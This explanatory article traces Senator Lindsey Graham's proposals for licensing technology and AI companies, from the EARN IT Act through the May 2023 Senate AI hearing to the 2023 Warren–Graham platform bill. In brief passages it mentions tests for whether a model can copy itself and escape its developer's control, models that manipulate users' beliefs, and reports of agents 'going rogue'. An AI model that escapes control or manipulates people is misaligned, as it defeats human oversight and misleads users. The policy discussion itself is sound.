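# Senator Lindsey Graham's call for an AI licensing agency

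## Graham and technology regulation before May 2023

Lindsey Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, told a Senate hearing on May 16, 2023 that companies making powerful AI tools should need a federal license, and that a new agency should be able to take it away. Two months later, he and Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, introduced the Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act, which would have licensed the largest digital platforms. Graham died in office on July 11, 2026.

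Graham entered the Senate in 2003. His most important post for technology policy was on the Judiciary Committee, which he chaired from 2019 to 2021. He was its ranking member, the senior senator from the minority party, from 2023 to 2025, when the AI hearing took place and he and Warren launched their bill. From January 2025 until his death, he chaired the Budget Committee, where he helped push the second Trump administration's agenda through Congress, according to Roll Call's *Lindsey Graham, defense hawk and four-term senator, dead at 71* (2026).

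Graham was interested in regulating technology companies before he was interested in AI. On April 10, 2018, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, testified to the Senate after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. Graham pressed him to name a direct competitor, which Zuckerberg struggled to do. Graham also asked whether he would send Congress proposals for regulating his industry, and Zuckerberg said he would. Graham's first detailed proposal, two years later, relied mostly on lawsuits.

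### Section 230 and the EARN IT Act

The obstacle to those lawsuits was Section 230, the 1996 law that shields online services from most suits over content posted by their users. Suppose someone falsely writes on a social network that a named teacher abuses children, and the post spreads and she loses her job. She can sue the author if she can identify them, but she generally cannot sue the social network, even if she reported the post and the company left it up. The law also protects services that remove material in good faith, so users whose posts are taken down have little recourse either.

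Section 230 shields companies from liability for what users post, but not for their own conduct. Riana Pfefferkorn (2020), in *The EARN IT Act Threatens Our Online Freedoms*, noted that it blocks most civil suits and state prosecutions but leaves federal criminal law untouched. Brannon and Holmes (2021), in *Section 230*, a Congressional Research Service overview, wrote that if Congress repealed the law, the First Amendment might still defeat some claims over hosting other people's speech, though it probably protects companies less than the statute does.

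On March 5, 2020, Graham and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, introduced the EARN IT Act (the Eliminating Abusive and Rampant Neglect of Interactive Technologies Act), which targeted the part of companies' immunity that covered images and videos of child sexual abuse. Under the original text of the U.S. Senate's *EARN IT Act of 2020* (2020), companies would have had to earn that immunity. A commission of 19 members, chaired by the attorney general, would draft best practices for preventing and reporting such material. The practices would need the support of at least 14 members, then the attorney general's approval, and then enactment by Congress through a fast-track procedure. A company would keep its immunity if an officer certified that it followed the practices, or if it had taken reasonable measures of its own. An officer who knowingly made a false certification would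 risk two years in prison.

This already had much in common with licensing, since a company would have had to meet conditions set by the government to keep a legal privilege. But a company that refused could have kept operating and would have lost only a defense in court.

The scheme lasted four months, until the Judiciary Committee, which Graham chaired, approved a rewrite on July 2, 2020. The rewrite removed the immunity for child sexual abuse material and made the best practices voluntary. Pfefferkorn pointed out that this left companies with no immunity to earn. Graham and Blumenthal kept the new design when they reintroduced the bill on April 19, 2023. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's announcement, *Graham, Blumenthal Reintroduce EARN IT Act*, the bill would have allowed federal civil suits, state civil suits and state prosecutions against companies over such material, and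 created a commission to write voluntary guidance.

Much of the opposition concerned end-to-end encryption, which scrambles a message so that only the sender and the recipient can read it. A company that offers it cannot scan messages for illegal images. Critics feared that companies would drop encryption to avoid being blamed for what they could not see. In 2020 the committee had adopted an amendment by Patrick Leahy, a Democrat from Vermont, that barred holding a company liable for using encryption. The 2023 version gave less protection. TechFreedom (2023), a think tank that opposed the bill, wrote that encryption could not serve as "an independent basis for liability" but that courts could consider it as evidence for other claims, including those under state laws that require only recklessness or negligence. According to a Stanford Law School analysis of a 2020 House version with the same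 wording, a plaintiff could not win a case against WhatsApp merely because it encrypts messages, but could use the encryption as evidence of recklessness.

Pfefferkorn argued that companies facing the laws of fifty states would delete a great deal of lawful material to be safe. She also saw a risk that the bill would undermine prosecutions, because a court may treat a company as a government agent if the government in effect forces it to search its users' files. The court could then find that the search violated the Fourth Amendment and throw out the evidence. The ACLU told senators that even the amended 2020 bill would undermine privacy and harm LGBTQ people, sex workers and protesters.

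The sponsors replied that they did not intend to force companies to build back doors into encrypted services. Blumenthal defended the bill as a "narrow, targeted carve-out" from Section 230, and said that companies might use a blanket exemption for encryption as a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Their reply answers the charge that the bill banned encryption, but does much less to address the worry about evidence, since a company that had chosen not to be able to read messages would still have had more to explain to a jury than one that could. Graham had also given critics a reason for suspicion by introducing a separate bill, the Lawful Access to Encrypted Data Act, days before the July 2020 vote. Pfefferkorn described that bill as forcing providers to build in back doors.

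The Judiciary Committee approved the EARN IT Act unanimously in July 2020, in February 2022 and again on May 4, 2023, but those votes overstate the bill's support. Communications Daily's *Unanimous Senate Judiciary Passes Earn It Act for Third Time* (2023) names four members, one Republican and three Democrats, who let the bill through in 2023 while criticizing its wording on recklessness, speech or encryption. Before the 2023 committee vote, it had never received a vote on the Senate floor or in any House committee. The official record at GovInfo (2023) shows that the 2023 bill reached the Senate calendar on May 15 and went no further. According to Concerned Women for America's *Ending Child Exploitation Starts with Reforming Big Tech Liability*, Graham tried to pass it on the floor by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. The bill never became law, and Section 230 was still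 in force in December 2025, when Graham's office announced a bill to repeal it in *Graham Leads Bill to Sunset Section 230 Immunity, Protect Americans Online* (2025).

### How a license differs from a lawsuit

By 2022 Graham had added a different tool, licensing. A license is government permission that a company must have to build, release or operate something. A licensing agency can grant, refuse or revoke licenses, and it sets their conditions and checks that companies comply.

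The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses commercial reactors, is about as strict a licensing agency as the federal government has. To apply for a license to run a reactor, a company must submit a detailed safety analysis and a report on the environmental effects. The commission's staff check the design against its rules and send back questions, and people the plant would affect can ask for a hearing. The commission attaches conditions to the license, such as operating limits and a list of the safety equipment that must work before the reactor may run. Inspectors check the plant, and some work there full time. If the company breaks the conditions, the commission can fine it, order a shutdown, or suspend or revoke the license.

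Agencies rarely revoke a license outright, and they can do a lot without revoking one. In March 1987 the commission ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. The commission did not wait for someone to be hurt, and the plant stayed closed for about two years.

Under a liability system, a company needs no permission to release a product, and a court steps in only after someone has suffered harm and can show who caused it. The prospect of paying damages is supposed to make companies careful in advance. Officials don't have to decide beforehand what a safe product looks like, which is an advantage with a new technology. Liability works badly when victims cannot trace the harm to anyone, or when the damage is larger than any company could pay for. Licensing can stop a dangerous product before it reaches anyone,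 but it also imposes delay and paperwork on harmless products, and the agency has to know enough to tell the two apart.

In spring 2023 no federal body licensed AI systems in general, but several had power over particular uses. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, could act against a company that lied about its AI product. On April 25 it joined the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the Justice Department's civil rights division in declaring that existing law already applied to automated systems, such as those used in lending and hiring. The Food and Drug Administration came closest to licensing, because it reviewed many AI medical devices before they went on sale. None of these bodies could require a company to get approval before releasing a general-purpose chatbot.

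### The plan with Warren

Graham's plan for a licensing agency, then meant for social media, became public at a Judiciary Committee hearing on September 13, 2022. The witness was Peiter Zatko, Twitter's former head of security, who accused the company of leaving user data exposed and misleading regulators about it. Graham told him that he was working on a new regulatory system with "Elizabeth Warren — of all people", as quoted in Courthouse News' *Twitter's cybersecurity flaws pose national security risk, whistleblower tells Congress*. Graham had already co-sponsored the ACCESS Act that May, a bill to make the largest platforms let users move their data to competitors, according to Senator Mark Warner's office's *Lawmakers Reintroduce Bipartisan Legislation to Encourage Competition in Social Media* (2022).

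According to the Tech Policy Press transcript, Graham said, "If you drive a car, you need a license," and made the same point about real estate and the practice of law. He then asked Zatko whether a social media company needed a license and whether people could sue one that wronged them. Zatko knew of no license and was unsure about lawsuits, but Graham said people could not sue. With neither control in place, he thought it naive to be shocked at the result. He added that the FTC dated from 1914 and was outgunned. He wanted an agency with power over privacy and content moderation, a duty on companies to protect their sites against foreign interference and crime, and an outside appeal for users whose posts a company had removed.

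"You can't sue them" was too broad, for the reasons given above. The comparison with drivers is also loose, since a driver's license certifies that one person is competent, while a license for a company serving hundreds of millions of people would be more like one for a reactor. Zatko's testimony offers a better argument for licensing. Twitter had agreed earlier that year to pay $150 million for breaking a 2011 settlement with the FTC, and he said that one-time fines did not bother the company at all, because it treated them as a cost of business. Executives were afraid, however, that a regulator might forbid them to make money from a type of data they had repeatedly mishandled. The power to revoke a license is a stronger form of that threat.

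But Zatko also thought that regulators already had tools that worked and were failing to pick the right ones, which points toward repairing the FTC. Several Republicans drew that conclusion within days. Graham had announced at the hearing that Josh Hawley of Missouri would join him and Warren, but Hawley then told reporters that he was "pretty skeptical out of the gate" and would rather reform the existing agencies than add one, according to Communications Daily's *Big Tech Concept From Warren, Graham Divides Senate* (2022). John Cornyn of Texas and Chuck Grassley of Iowa also preferred to make the FTC do its job. Interest in a new agency came from Democrats, including Blumenthal and the committee's chair, Dick Durbin of Illinois.

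Graham was already considering licenses, though he gave few details. Asked what the regulator would cover, he told Communications Daily, "It's a license, right?" A company would have to meet set requirements to get one, and he gave content moderation as an example. The Washington Times (2022) reported that the agency might revoke a license if a company censored too much or failed to stop criminal activity or foreign interference. Revoking a license for excessive censorship would have been hard to defend in court, because a federal agency would be deciding whether a private company had removed too much speech. A congressional aide confirmed that Graham and Warren were working together but said a final agreement was not imminent, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2022).

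Graham was still promising the bill on November 30, when he said on Fox News that he would unveil a "digital regulatory commission" with Warren for companies "like Apple, and Twitter, and Google", as PoliticusUSA (2022) reported. He again gave Section 230 as the reason, saying that people could not sue these companies and that no existing regulation worked.

"We're going to pass the EARN IT Act today, but it'll go nowhere," Graham said at the committee vote on May 4, 2023, twelve days before he questioned the head of OpenAI. He blamed the technology companies' influence over Congress. The Washington Times (2023), which reported the remark, described his work with Warren on the commission as his fallback plan. Communications Daily reported that he told the committee the new regulator would license social media platforms much as states license real estate agents, and that he would move to repeal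 Section 230 altogether if both bills failed.

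## The Senate hearing of May 16, 2023

Graham extended his licensing idea from social media to AI at a hearing of the Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. Blumenthal chaired the subcommittee and Hawley was its ranking member. Graham did not sit on it, but he attended as ranking member of the full committee. The witnesses were Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which had launched the chatbot ChatGPT six months earlier; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University known for criticizing current AI. According to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Graham gave up his opening statement because he wanted to hear from the witnesses.

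Licensing had come up before Graham's turn to ask questions. Altman had suggested in his opening statement that the government might combine licensing and testing requirements for models "above a threshold of capabilities". Marcus had told Durbin that the country probably needed a cabinet-level organization for AI.

### Graham's questions

Each senator had seven minutes, and Graham started his with Section 230 and the mistakes he thought Congress had made with social media. He described a mother who calls a company three times because other children are using its app to bully her child. The company's terms of use promise to prevent bullying, but nobody responds. The child kills herself, and the family cannot sue. Graham asked the witnesses whether they agreed that this should not happen again, and Altman said he did. Marcus pointed out that reproducing content is different from generating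 it, which matters because a chatbot writes its own text and Section 230 covers only what users post.

Graham then asked Altman whether someone harmed by ChatGPT could sue OpenAI. Altman said the question was beyond his legal expertise. He added that OpenAI was not claiming Section 230's protection and that companies should bear clear responsibility.

Graham told Marcus that statutes, courts and agencies were the three "time-tested" ways to protect consumers. He said that there were no statutes for AI, and that its victims might be able to sue, although victims of social media could not. He overstated the lack of statutes, given the four agencies' joint declaration in April.

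Graham then compared AI to nuclear power, saying that nobody can build a nuclear plant without a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. He asked Altman whether his tools should need a license too. "Yes. We've been calling for this," Altman said. Graham asked whether the best way to do it was an agency "more nimble and smarter than Congress, which should be easy to create". Altman said he would be enthusiastic about that, and Marcus said, "Absolutely."

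Montgomery disagreed and wanted to build on existing regulators. Graham interrupted to say that no existing agency was working. She admitted that none of them regulated the technology itself, but when he asked whether one should, she said, "I don't think so." He then asked whether a company should need a license to produce one of these tools, and she answered, "some of them, potentially, yes". Graham said he could not understand why she saw no need for an agency to deal with perhaps the most transformative technology ever. Axios (2023) called it a "dicey exchange" that made the gap between OpenAI and IBM clear.

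Montgomery moved closer to supporting a new agency later in the hearing. She told Chris Coons, a Democrat from Delaware, that she did not want to delay action on present risks while waiting for a new agency. Coons replied that the existing regulators lacked money and legal powers, and she agreed. When Cory Booker, a Democrat from New Jersey, asked whether she could imagine a need for a specialized agency like those that regulate cars, she said, "Oh, absolutely."

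Near the end of his time, Graham proposed that Congress give power over AI companies to an agency that "issues them a license and can take it away". He said that the prospect of being put out of business would give companies a reason to behave. Altman agreed that an agency should have that power. Graham then warned that no international arrangement would work without dealing with China. Altman answered that the world needed some set of standards or controls with global effect, though not necessarily a new organization. With a minute left, Graham asked whether AI could let a drone select its own target. Altman said that "we shouldn't allow that", and answered "Sure" when Graham asked whether it was possible.

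Graham never said what he meant by "these tools," which could have covered every chatbot or only a few of the largest models. His comparison with nuclear plants suggests a separate license for each model, but his remark about putting companies out of business suggests one license for the whole company. He also did not say what an applicant would have to prove, and his examples don't settle the question. The bullied child is an argument for letting families sue. Ladder makers, whom he also mentioned, have to worry about safety standards and lawsuits but don't need a federal license. A civilian agency would probably have had little say over military drones, another of his examples.

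### The license Altman had in mind

Altman gave other senators much more detail. John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, asked each witness for two or three rules they would impose if they were in charge. Altman first proposed a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", make sure developers met safety standards, and revoke the licenses of those that did not. He also wanted tests that a model would have to pass before release, such as one for whether it could copy itself and escape from its developer's control. Finally, he wanted independent experts to audit the results, so that the company and the agency would not be the only judges.

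Jon Ossoff, a Democrat from Georgia, asked Altman where the law should draw the line. Altman said the easiest option was a compute threshold, based on how much computation goes into training a model. The threshold would have to come down as developers found more efficient methods. He preferred a capability threshold, based on what the model can do, though he thought it would be harder to write. Pressed for examples, he suggested models that could influence a person's behavior or beliefs, or help create new biological agents.

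Altman wanted licensing for future artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, rather than for the AI of 2023. He said this in reply to Mazie Hirono, a Democrat from Hawaii, who could not picture a scheme big enough for so vast a technology. His reply fits poorly with the examples he gave Ossoff. A license for every model that can influence beliefs would arguably have covered GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time. Altman had told Hawley earlier that the ability of these models to manipulate and persuade was one of his greatest concerns, and Marcus had cited research in which a language model changed its users' views.

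Altman again focused on future models in his written answers, dated June 22 and published as *Questions for the Record* (2023). He supported registration, disclosure and licensing for "future generations of the most highly capable foundation models". Foundation models are large models, such as GPT-4, that people can adapt to many tasks. Licensees might have to assess risks before release and protect their systems with state-of-the-art security. He wrote that there were still open questions about how to define the models covered and how to spare smaller firms unnecessary burdens.

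Graham and Altman agreed less than their exchange suggests. Graham was worried about a product that people were already using, and the license Altman described would not have covered it. Marcus was closer to Graham. He wanted a review like the Food and Drug Administration's before a company released a system to, say, 100 million people, with outside scientists judging whether its benefits outweighed its harms. An agency would monitor the product after release and could recall it. Marcus based the requirement on the number of people exposed, so a widely used chatbot would need approval even if it was far from general intelligence.

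Altman's support for regulation did not last. Fortune (2025) reported that by May 2025 he was telling senators that ill-considered rules should not slow down American AI.

### Objections in the room

The law firm Pillsbury named four senators as backing a federal AI agency at the hearing. Graham was the only Republican, and the others were Durbin, Booker and Peter Welch of Vermont. Welch repeated Graham's comparison with nuclear reactors and said Congress could never keep up with technology on its own.

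Hawley was doubtful, as he had been about Graham's agency for social media. He said that agencies usually end up controlled by the interests they are supposed to regulate, a problem known as regulatory capture, and that this had been the country's history for a hundred years. He instead proposed a private right of action, which would let harmed individuals sue without waiting for a government agency. People who had received false medical or election information from a chatbot, for example, could sue its maker, alone or in a class action.

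Altman asked whether people couldn't sue already. Hawley said he knew of no federal law that guaranteed the right to sue over harms from generative AI. Marcus thought relying on lawsuits would make many lawyers wealthy and work too slowly, since a case can take a decade or more. He also said existing law had no good way to deal with someone who produces billions of pieces of misinformation, and that it was unclear whether Section 230 protected AI companies. Hawley answered that Congress could easily exclude generative AI from Section 230, and that the threat of a $100 billion lawsuit would influence a company long before any verdict. Montgomery added that a company that discriminates in lending or hiring is already responsible, even if it relied on an AI tool.

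Hawley had the stronger argument about speed, but Marcus's point about misinformation is serious. If a billion fake posts each mislead a few people slightly, hardly anyone has a loss large enough to take to court. Graham's list included both courts and agencies, so he did not have to choose between them. None of the witnesses answered Hawley's charge of regulatory capture.

When Welch asked what could go wrong with an agency, Marcus warned that the government might appear to act while nothing changed, and that the rules might be so burdensome that only big companies could follow them. Altman had just said that regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leaders, and that start-ups, open-source projects and independent researchers needed room to work. But Altman didn't want to exempt these smaller groups from everything, because a smaller model can also do great harm.

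This objection was also popular outside the hearing. That week, the free-market advocacy group Americans for Prosperity published *Congress should not create Sam Altman's regulatory moat for AI*, which argued that licensing would burden competitors with compliance costs and help China catch up.

A threshold only partly addresses this concern. Suppose getting a license costs $10 million in testing, security and legal work. A student whose project falls below the threshold would pay nothing, and OpenAI could easily afford the cost. But a start-up that had raised $50 million would spend a fifth of it on getting licensed, just as it was about to build its first model good enough to compete with OpenAI's.

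Blumenthal did not oppose a new agency, but he doubted that it would be competent. He had spent most of his career in law enforcement, including twenty years as Connecticut's attorney general, and he said that Congress could create ten new agencies and the companies would still "run circles around them" unless the agencies had enough money and scientific expertise. He estimated that government regulation had five failures for every success. At the end, he said that the slowness of Congress might be a reason to have an agency.

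Montgomery objected to regulating the underlying technology. IBM wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI instead, with the strictest rules for the riskiest. A program that screens job applicants would face tests for bias, while one that suggests recipes might face no special rules. Hirono replied that the same general-purpose system can write a joke or help with election fraud, so she did not see how regulators would separate the uses. Rules for employers and banks can deal with hiring and lending, but they do little about criminals, who ignore the rules anyway, so it makes more sense to control the models that could help them.

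### Could a licensing agency work?

Two months later, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made the most detailed early case for licensing. Several contributors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, though the paper notes that their names do not commit their employers or imply agreement with every claim. It overlaps with Altman's written answers and lists the same four precedents for licensing in the same order: air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking.

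The paper is about "frontier" models, meaning foundation models that could pose severe risks to public safety. Their developers may not know in advance what a new model can do, they cannot reliably stop people from misusing it, and once others steal or copy it, nobody can recall it. Fines punish a company after it breaks the rules, which may be too late. Anderljung and colleagues therefore considered requiring a license to release a frontier model widely, as with a new drug, and perhaps another to develop one.

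The development license would matter because a model can do damage before its release. Thieves might steal it, or the company might use it internally and never sell it. To get permission to train a model, a developer might have to assess the risks and show that its security was good enough. The paper gives the example of experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate before they can be tested.

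The paper sorts models by their knowledge of biology to show how risk could determine what a company may do. A chatbot that can answer elementary-school questions would need no special restrictions. An assistant that can help develop vaccines but also predict which pathogens would escape them might be safe to release only with strong safeguards, such as checks on who its users are. A system that can design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture should stay off the market.

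Anderljung and colleagues supported a much narrower use of licensing than Graham seemed to want. They thought it was justified only for the most dangerous AI activities, where weaker rules looked inadequate, and that imposing it on the systems of 2023 could be excessive. They also admitted that their definition of a frontier model was too imprecise for a law and that tests for dangerous capabilities were at an early stage. An AI inspector in 2023 would have had few established rules to apply, unlike an inspector checking the design of a nuclear reactor.

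The difficulty of setting an approval test for AI is central to *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024), a law review article that assesses several ways of regulating AI. Guha and colleagues noted that approval tests work best when they imitate real use, as crash tests imitate common car accidents. A foundation model has no single use, and nobody knows all its uses when the developer finishes training it, so regulators would struggle to say what counts as passing.

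The objection is strong against a license meant to guarantee that a chatbot is safe for every user and use, but weaker against Altman's version. An examiner can test whether a model helps people make a biological weapon without knowing what most customers will use it for. The result still has to be compared with what people could do without the model. Anderljung and colleagues held that a capability should count as dangerous only if it adds significantly to that. Guha and colleagues found that Wikipedia gave pointers on causing a pandemic much like those in a widely reported study of chatbots, and suggested that controls on laboratories and materials might do more good. Findings about early chatbots are little evidence about later and much more capable ones, so an agency would have to keep repeating the comparison.

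Guha and colleagues also raised the problem that companies keep changing their models after release. An update can fix a bug, but it can also alter a model's behavior or make it easier to misuse. Requiring a new license for every update would delay repairs, while requiring none would let a company get approval for one model and end up selling a rather different one. Anderljung and colleagues proposed a lighter risk assessment before large updates and at regular intervals, perhaps every three months. According to Altman's written answers, OpenAI already did something similar internally, testing completely new models extensively and running only some of the tests on small changes. An agency would have to turn that kind of judgment into a rule that companies could not easily evade.

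Both groups took capture and market power seriously. Anderljung and colleagues connected capture to Blumenthal's worry about expertise, since an agency that knows less than the companies has to rely on them to explain the technology. They suggested hiring independent experts, involving many interest groups in writing the rules, and making officials wait before taking industry jobs. These steps would help against capture but would not remove the cost of compliance, which even an honest and expert agency would impose. Their paper also proposed subsidies for smaller developers. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a summary of the article by Guha and colleagues, warned that licensing might make the public less safe by hindering useful safety research.

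Jason Matheny, the head of the research organization RAND, also told senators that "we need a licensing regime", according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for how the government could approve advanced models.

More recent work has not settled the dispute. An American Enterprise Institute critique of a White House proposal to vet AI models repeated the argument about start-ups and recalled Altman's 2023 testimony. It also argued that if developers cannot predict or eliminate their own models' errors, a government certificate offers at most "a false sense of security". This is a good reason not to present a license as a guarantee, but a weaker reason against licensing, because an agency can refuse a model that fails a test even if passing does not prove that a model is safe.

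Hadfield, who had contributed to *Frontier AI Regulation*, discussed registration for frontier models in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026). Under a registration system, companies tell the government what they are building but usually don't have to wait for a detailed review, so officials can learn about the technology with less burden on developers. Registration becomes more like licensing if the government can strike a model off the register and forbid its use. Hadfield also discussed regulatory markets, in which companies buy oversight from private regulators that the government licenses and supervises. That might ease the shortage of expertise that worried Blumenthal, but the private regulators would compete for the business of the companies they oversee.

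Blumenthal was still pressing for one element of Altman's 2023 plan, independent audits. In a September letter about reports of OpenAI's agents "going rogue", he called for mandatory audits under his Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Blumenthal, 2026).

A licensing law would also have to survive in court. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, concluded that the First Amendment may protect some model algorithms or outputs but does not rule out regulation. They also warned that an agency needs proper legal authority and that its decisions must survive review. Graham's plan to have Congress create the agency would have helped establish that authority. But in 2024 the Supreme Court ended courts' deference to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws, so a statute that merely required a license for "these tools" would have left the agency exposed to lawsuits over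 who needed one.

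## The Warren–Graham bill of July 2023

On July 27, 2023, ten weeks after the hearing, Graham and Warren introduced S. 2597, the *Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act of 2023* (U.S. Congress, 2023). The 158-page bill would have amended the Clayton Act, a 1914 antitrust law, to create a commission for digital platforms. It included a license that a company could lose, as Graham had wanted in May, but required it for operators of the largest online services, whether or not they made AI.

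### The commission and its rules

*Warren, Graham Unveil Bipartisan Bill to Rein in Big Tech* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2023) describes the commission the senators proposed as an "independent, bipartisan regulator". The bill's text on GovInfo has sections on the commissioners, their power to write rules, advisory boards and complaints. The commission, the FTC and the Justice Department could each have enforced the new law against a company that broke it.

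The bill's competition rules would have banned large platforms from favoring their own products, forcing customers to buy one product to get another, or competing on a marketplace they owned, as Amazon does. The commission could also have reviewed mergers, including completed ones. The transparency rules would have required platforms to publish their terms of service and moderation practices and let users appeal decisions. The privacy rules would have given people access to their data, limited targeted advertising, and made companies take care not to harm users. The national security rules would have required platforms to have an American owner or subsidiary, identify bots, and limit data processing in certain countries.

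Most of the bill's provisions had appeared in earlier bills. Title VI was new and would have set up an Office of Licensing for Dominant Platforms. In *Senators Propose a Licensing Agency For AI and Other Digital Things* (2023), Lenhart, a former technology adviser in the House of Representatives, called it the first outline of such an agency.

### How the license would have worked

The bill would have required only dominant platforms, its category for the largest online services, to get a license. To fall into that category, a service had to be a "platform" and be big enough, measured by its monthly active users in the United States and its net annual sales. The Center for American Progress, a think tank that endorsed the bill, put the required number of users in the "tens of millions".

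The bill defined platforms broadly, as websites, apps, operating systems, advertising exchanges, digital assistants and other digital services that met at least one of several criteria. A service qualified if users could post content for others to see or interact with content there, as on a social network. It also qualified if it helped people buy and sell, as an online store does, or if it allowed "user searches or queries that access or display a large volume of information".

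A company would have had to apply to the new office for a license once its service reached the threshold, when tens of millions of Americans would already have been using it. Nuclear licensing, which Graham had praised in May, instead requires a company to get permission before it builds.

Every year after that, the company's top executives, including its chief executive and chief financial officer, would have had to certify jointly that the platform complied with the bill's rules. In 2002, after Enron collapsed, Congress similarly required chief executives and chief financial officers to certify their companies' financial reports. Signing a certification makes it harder for executives to claim later that nobody told them about a problem.

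The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies that reviews foreign takeovers for security risks, would also have examined each application from a foreign company. If it found a threat to national security, the licensing office would have had to refuse the license. A foreign company that used an American subsidiary to qualify would have had to keep the number of foreigners on the subsidiary's board below half of a quorum. A board of nine with a quorum of five, for example, could have had at most two foreign directors. None of the foreign directors could have been a citizen of a "foreign adversary" such as China.

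The office could have revoked a company's license for "repeated, egregious, and illegal misconduct" that harmed users, employees or communities, if the company had not taken steps to address it. Warren had proposed a similar penalty in her 2018 Accountable Capitalism Act, which would have required very large corporations to hold a federal charter that the government could revoke for repeated and egregious lawbreaking.

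Under these conditions, the office would have had trouble revoking a license. Suppose a social network ignored reports of child abuse images for three years, and courts found that it had broken the law several times. If it then hired a thousand moderators and replaced its head of safety, it could argue that it had addressed the misconduct.

A company without a license could not legally have run its dominant platform. Revoking a license would also have hurt the company's customers, including small businesses that sell or advertise on the platform, so the office would probably have hesitated to do it even when the law allowed. Graham had said in May that the prospect of being put out of business would make companies behave. His own bill made that outcome unlikely, and the commission's everyday powers would probably have mattered more. Lenhart noted that its investigators would have had sweeping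 access to monitor companies.

### OpenAI and Google under the bill

It was unclear from the start whether AI companies would have needed the license. A Senate aide named Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and Twitter as targets, according to a CNN report excerpted in AllSides' *Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham want a new agency to regulate tech* (2023). OpenAI was not on the list. CCIA (2023), a trade group for large technology companies, complained that the commission could regulate AI but that nobody could tell whether this meant all AI or only AI from a few chosen companies. Milken Institute's *Tech Regulation Digest* (2023) concluded that the license could extend to ChatGPT.

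In July 2023 OpenAI had a reasonable argument that ChatGPT was not a platform. Users could not see each other's conversations or buy things from one another. They did send it queries, but the chatbot composed its answers from what it had learned in training, and that month OpenAI switched off a test feature that let it browse the web. The company could have argued that ChatGPT did not "access or display" a large volume of information the way a search engine does. The commission could have replied that the definition named digital assistants and that users got a lot of information from this one.

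OpenAI might also have been too small to need a license. A Pew survey that month found that 18 percent of American adults, or about 47 million people, had ever used ChatGPT, but fewer would have used it in any given month. OpenAI had sales of only about $28 million in 2022. Snapchat was one of the smaller services that the Milken Institute expected to need a license, and its owner had sales of about $4.6 billion that year. OpenAI's sales grew quickly in 2023 but stayed far below that, so it would probably not have needed a license at first.

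By 2026 the bill would very likely have covered ChatGPT. OpenAI reported about 900 million weekly users worldwide early in the year. Even if only a tenth were American, that would be 90 million. The company's sales were running at more than $20 billion a year. ChatGPT could also search the web and help people shop, which made it much harder to argue that it was not a platform.

Google would have needed a license in both years, even if it had never built a chatbot. Its search engine answers queries, YouTube shows users each other's videos, and its app store sells software. Its parent company, Alphabet, had sales of $283 billion in 2022 and more than $400 billion in 2025.

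The license would not have covered either company's AI models as such. Once Google had a license for its search engine, it could have trained a new model and added it to the search results without the office's approval. OpenAI could have built a model far more capable than any on sale and used it only inside the company without needing a license for it. A start-up with few customers would have needed no license even if its model could help design a pathogen, while a giant online store would have needed one even if it used no AI. Altman's capability threshold would have reversed both results.

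The bill's other rules would have affected AI more than its licensing requirement. In Lenhart's example, the commission might have forbidden Google from favoring its own products by designing apps built on its language model to run faster on its own Android phones. Google, Amazon and Microsoft might have had to spin off their cloud businesses, which rent computing power to AI developers. A chatbot might have had to tell users when it blocked their prompts. But the bill did not require companies to publish details of their training data, and Lenhart was uneasy that it did not classify services by risk.

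She also pointed out that the privacy title had no size threshold. A small company selling a chatbot would have needed no license, but it would have had a duty not to design the product in a way likely to cause physical, economic, psychological or reputational injury. For instance, if the chatbot kept telling people that a named teacher had been convicted of a crime, the company might have broken that duty. This duty came closer than the license to addressing Graham's complaint in May about products that hurt people and leave them without a remedy. The bill was less clear about nonprofit developers, which are common in open-source AI.

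The bill addressed algorithms in several places. According to the Milken Institute, its privacy title was meant to prevent algorithmic discrimination. *Sec. 2501. Corporate Citizenship and Ownership* (2023), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, reproduces the ownership rules. These would have applied if citizens of a foreign adversary made up more than 10 percent of a platform's owners. The operator would then have had to prevent its staff abroad from accessing its algorithms and its data on American users. The threshold was poorly drafted because it counted owners and ignored how much each one owned. A company with one Chinese owner holding 40 percent of the shares and twenty American owners holding the rest would have fallen below it.

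Neither Warren's announcement nor the one-page summary from Senator Lindsey Graham's office mentioned AI. The sponsors made the connection six months later in a letter to Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, who had been holding forums on AI (Bennet, Welch and colleagues, 2024). Warren and Graham signed it with Welch and Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat who had a separate platform commission bill with Welch. They argued that the companies that had harmed children and crushed competitors were about to profit from AI, and that it would be a mistake to "fixate on AI" and ignore the wider industry. This was a reasonable argument for regulating Google, but not for leaving out a developer with a dangerous model and few users, which Graham's words in May would have covered.

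### Why Graham and Warren agreed

The two senators argued for the bill in a joint *New York Times* essay on the day they introduced it. They wrote that "nobody elected Big Tech executives to govern anything, let alone the entire digital world". They blamed the platforms for spreading child sexual abuse, drug trafficking and bullying, and said legal immunity let the companies operate without accountability. They accused Google of favoring its own travel services, Amazon of using small sellers' data to compete against them, and Apple of charging app makers crushing commissions.

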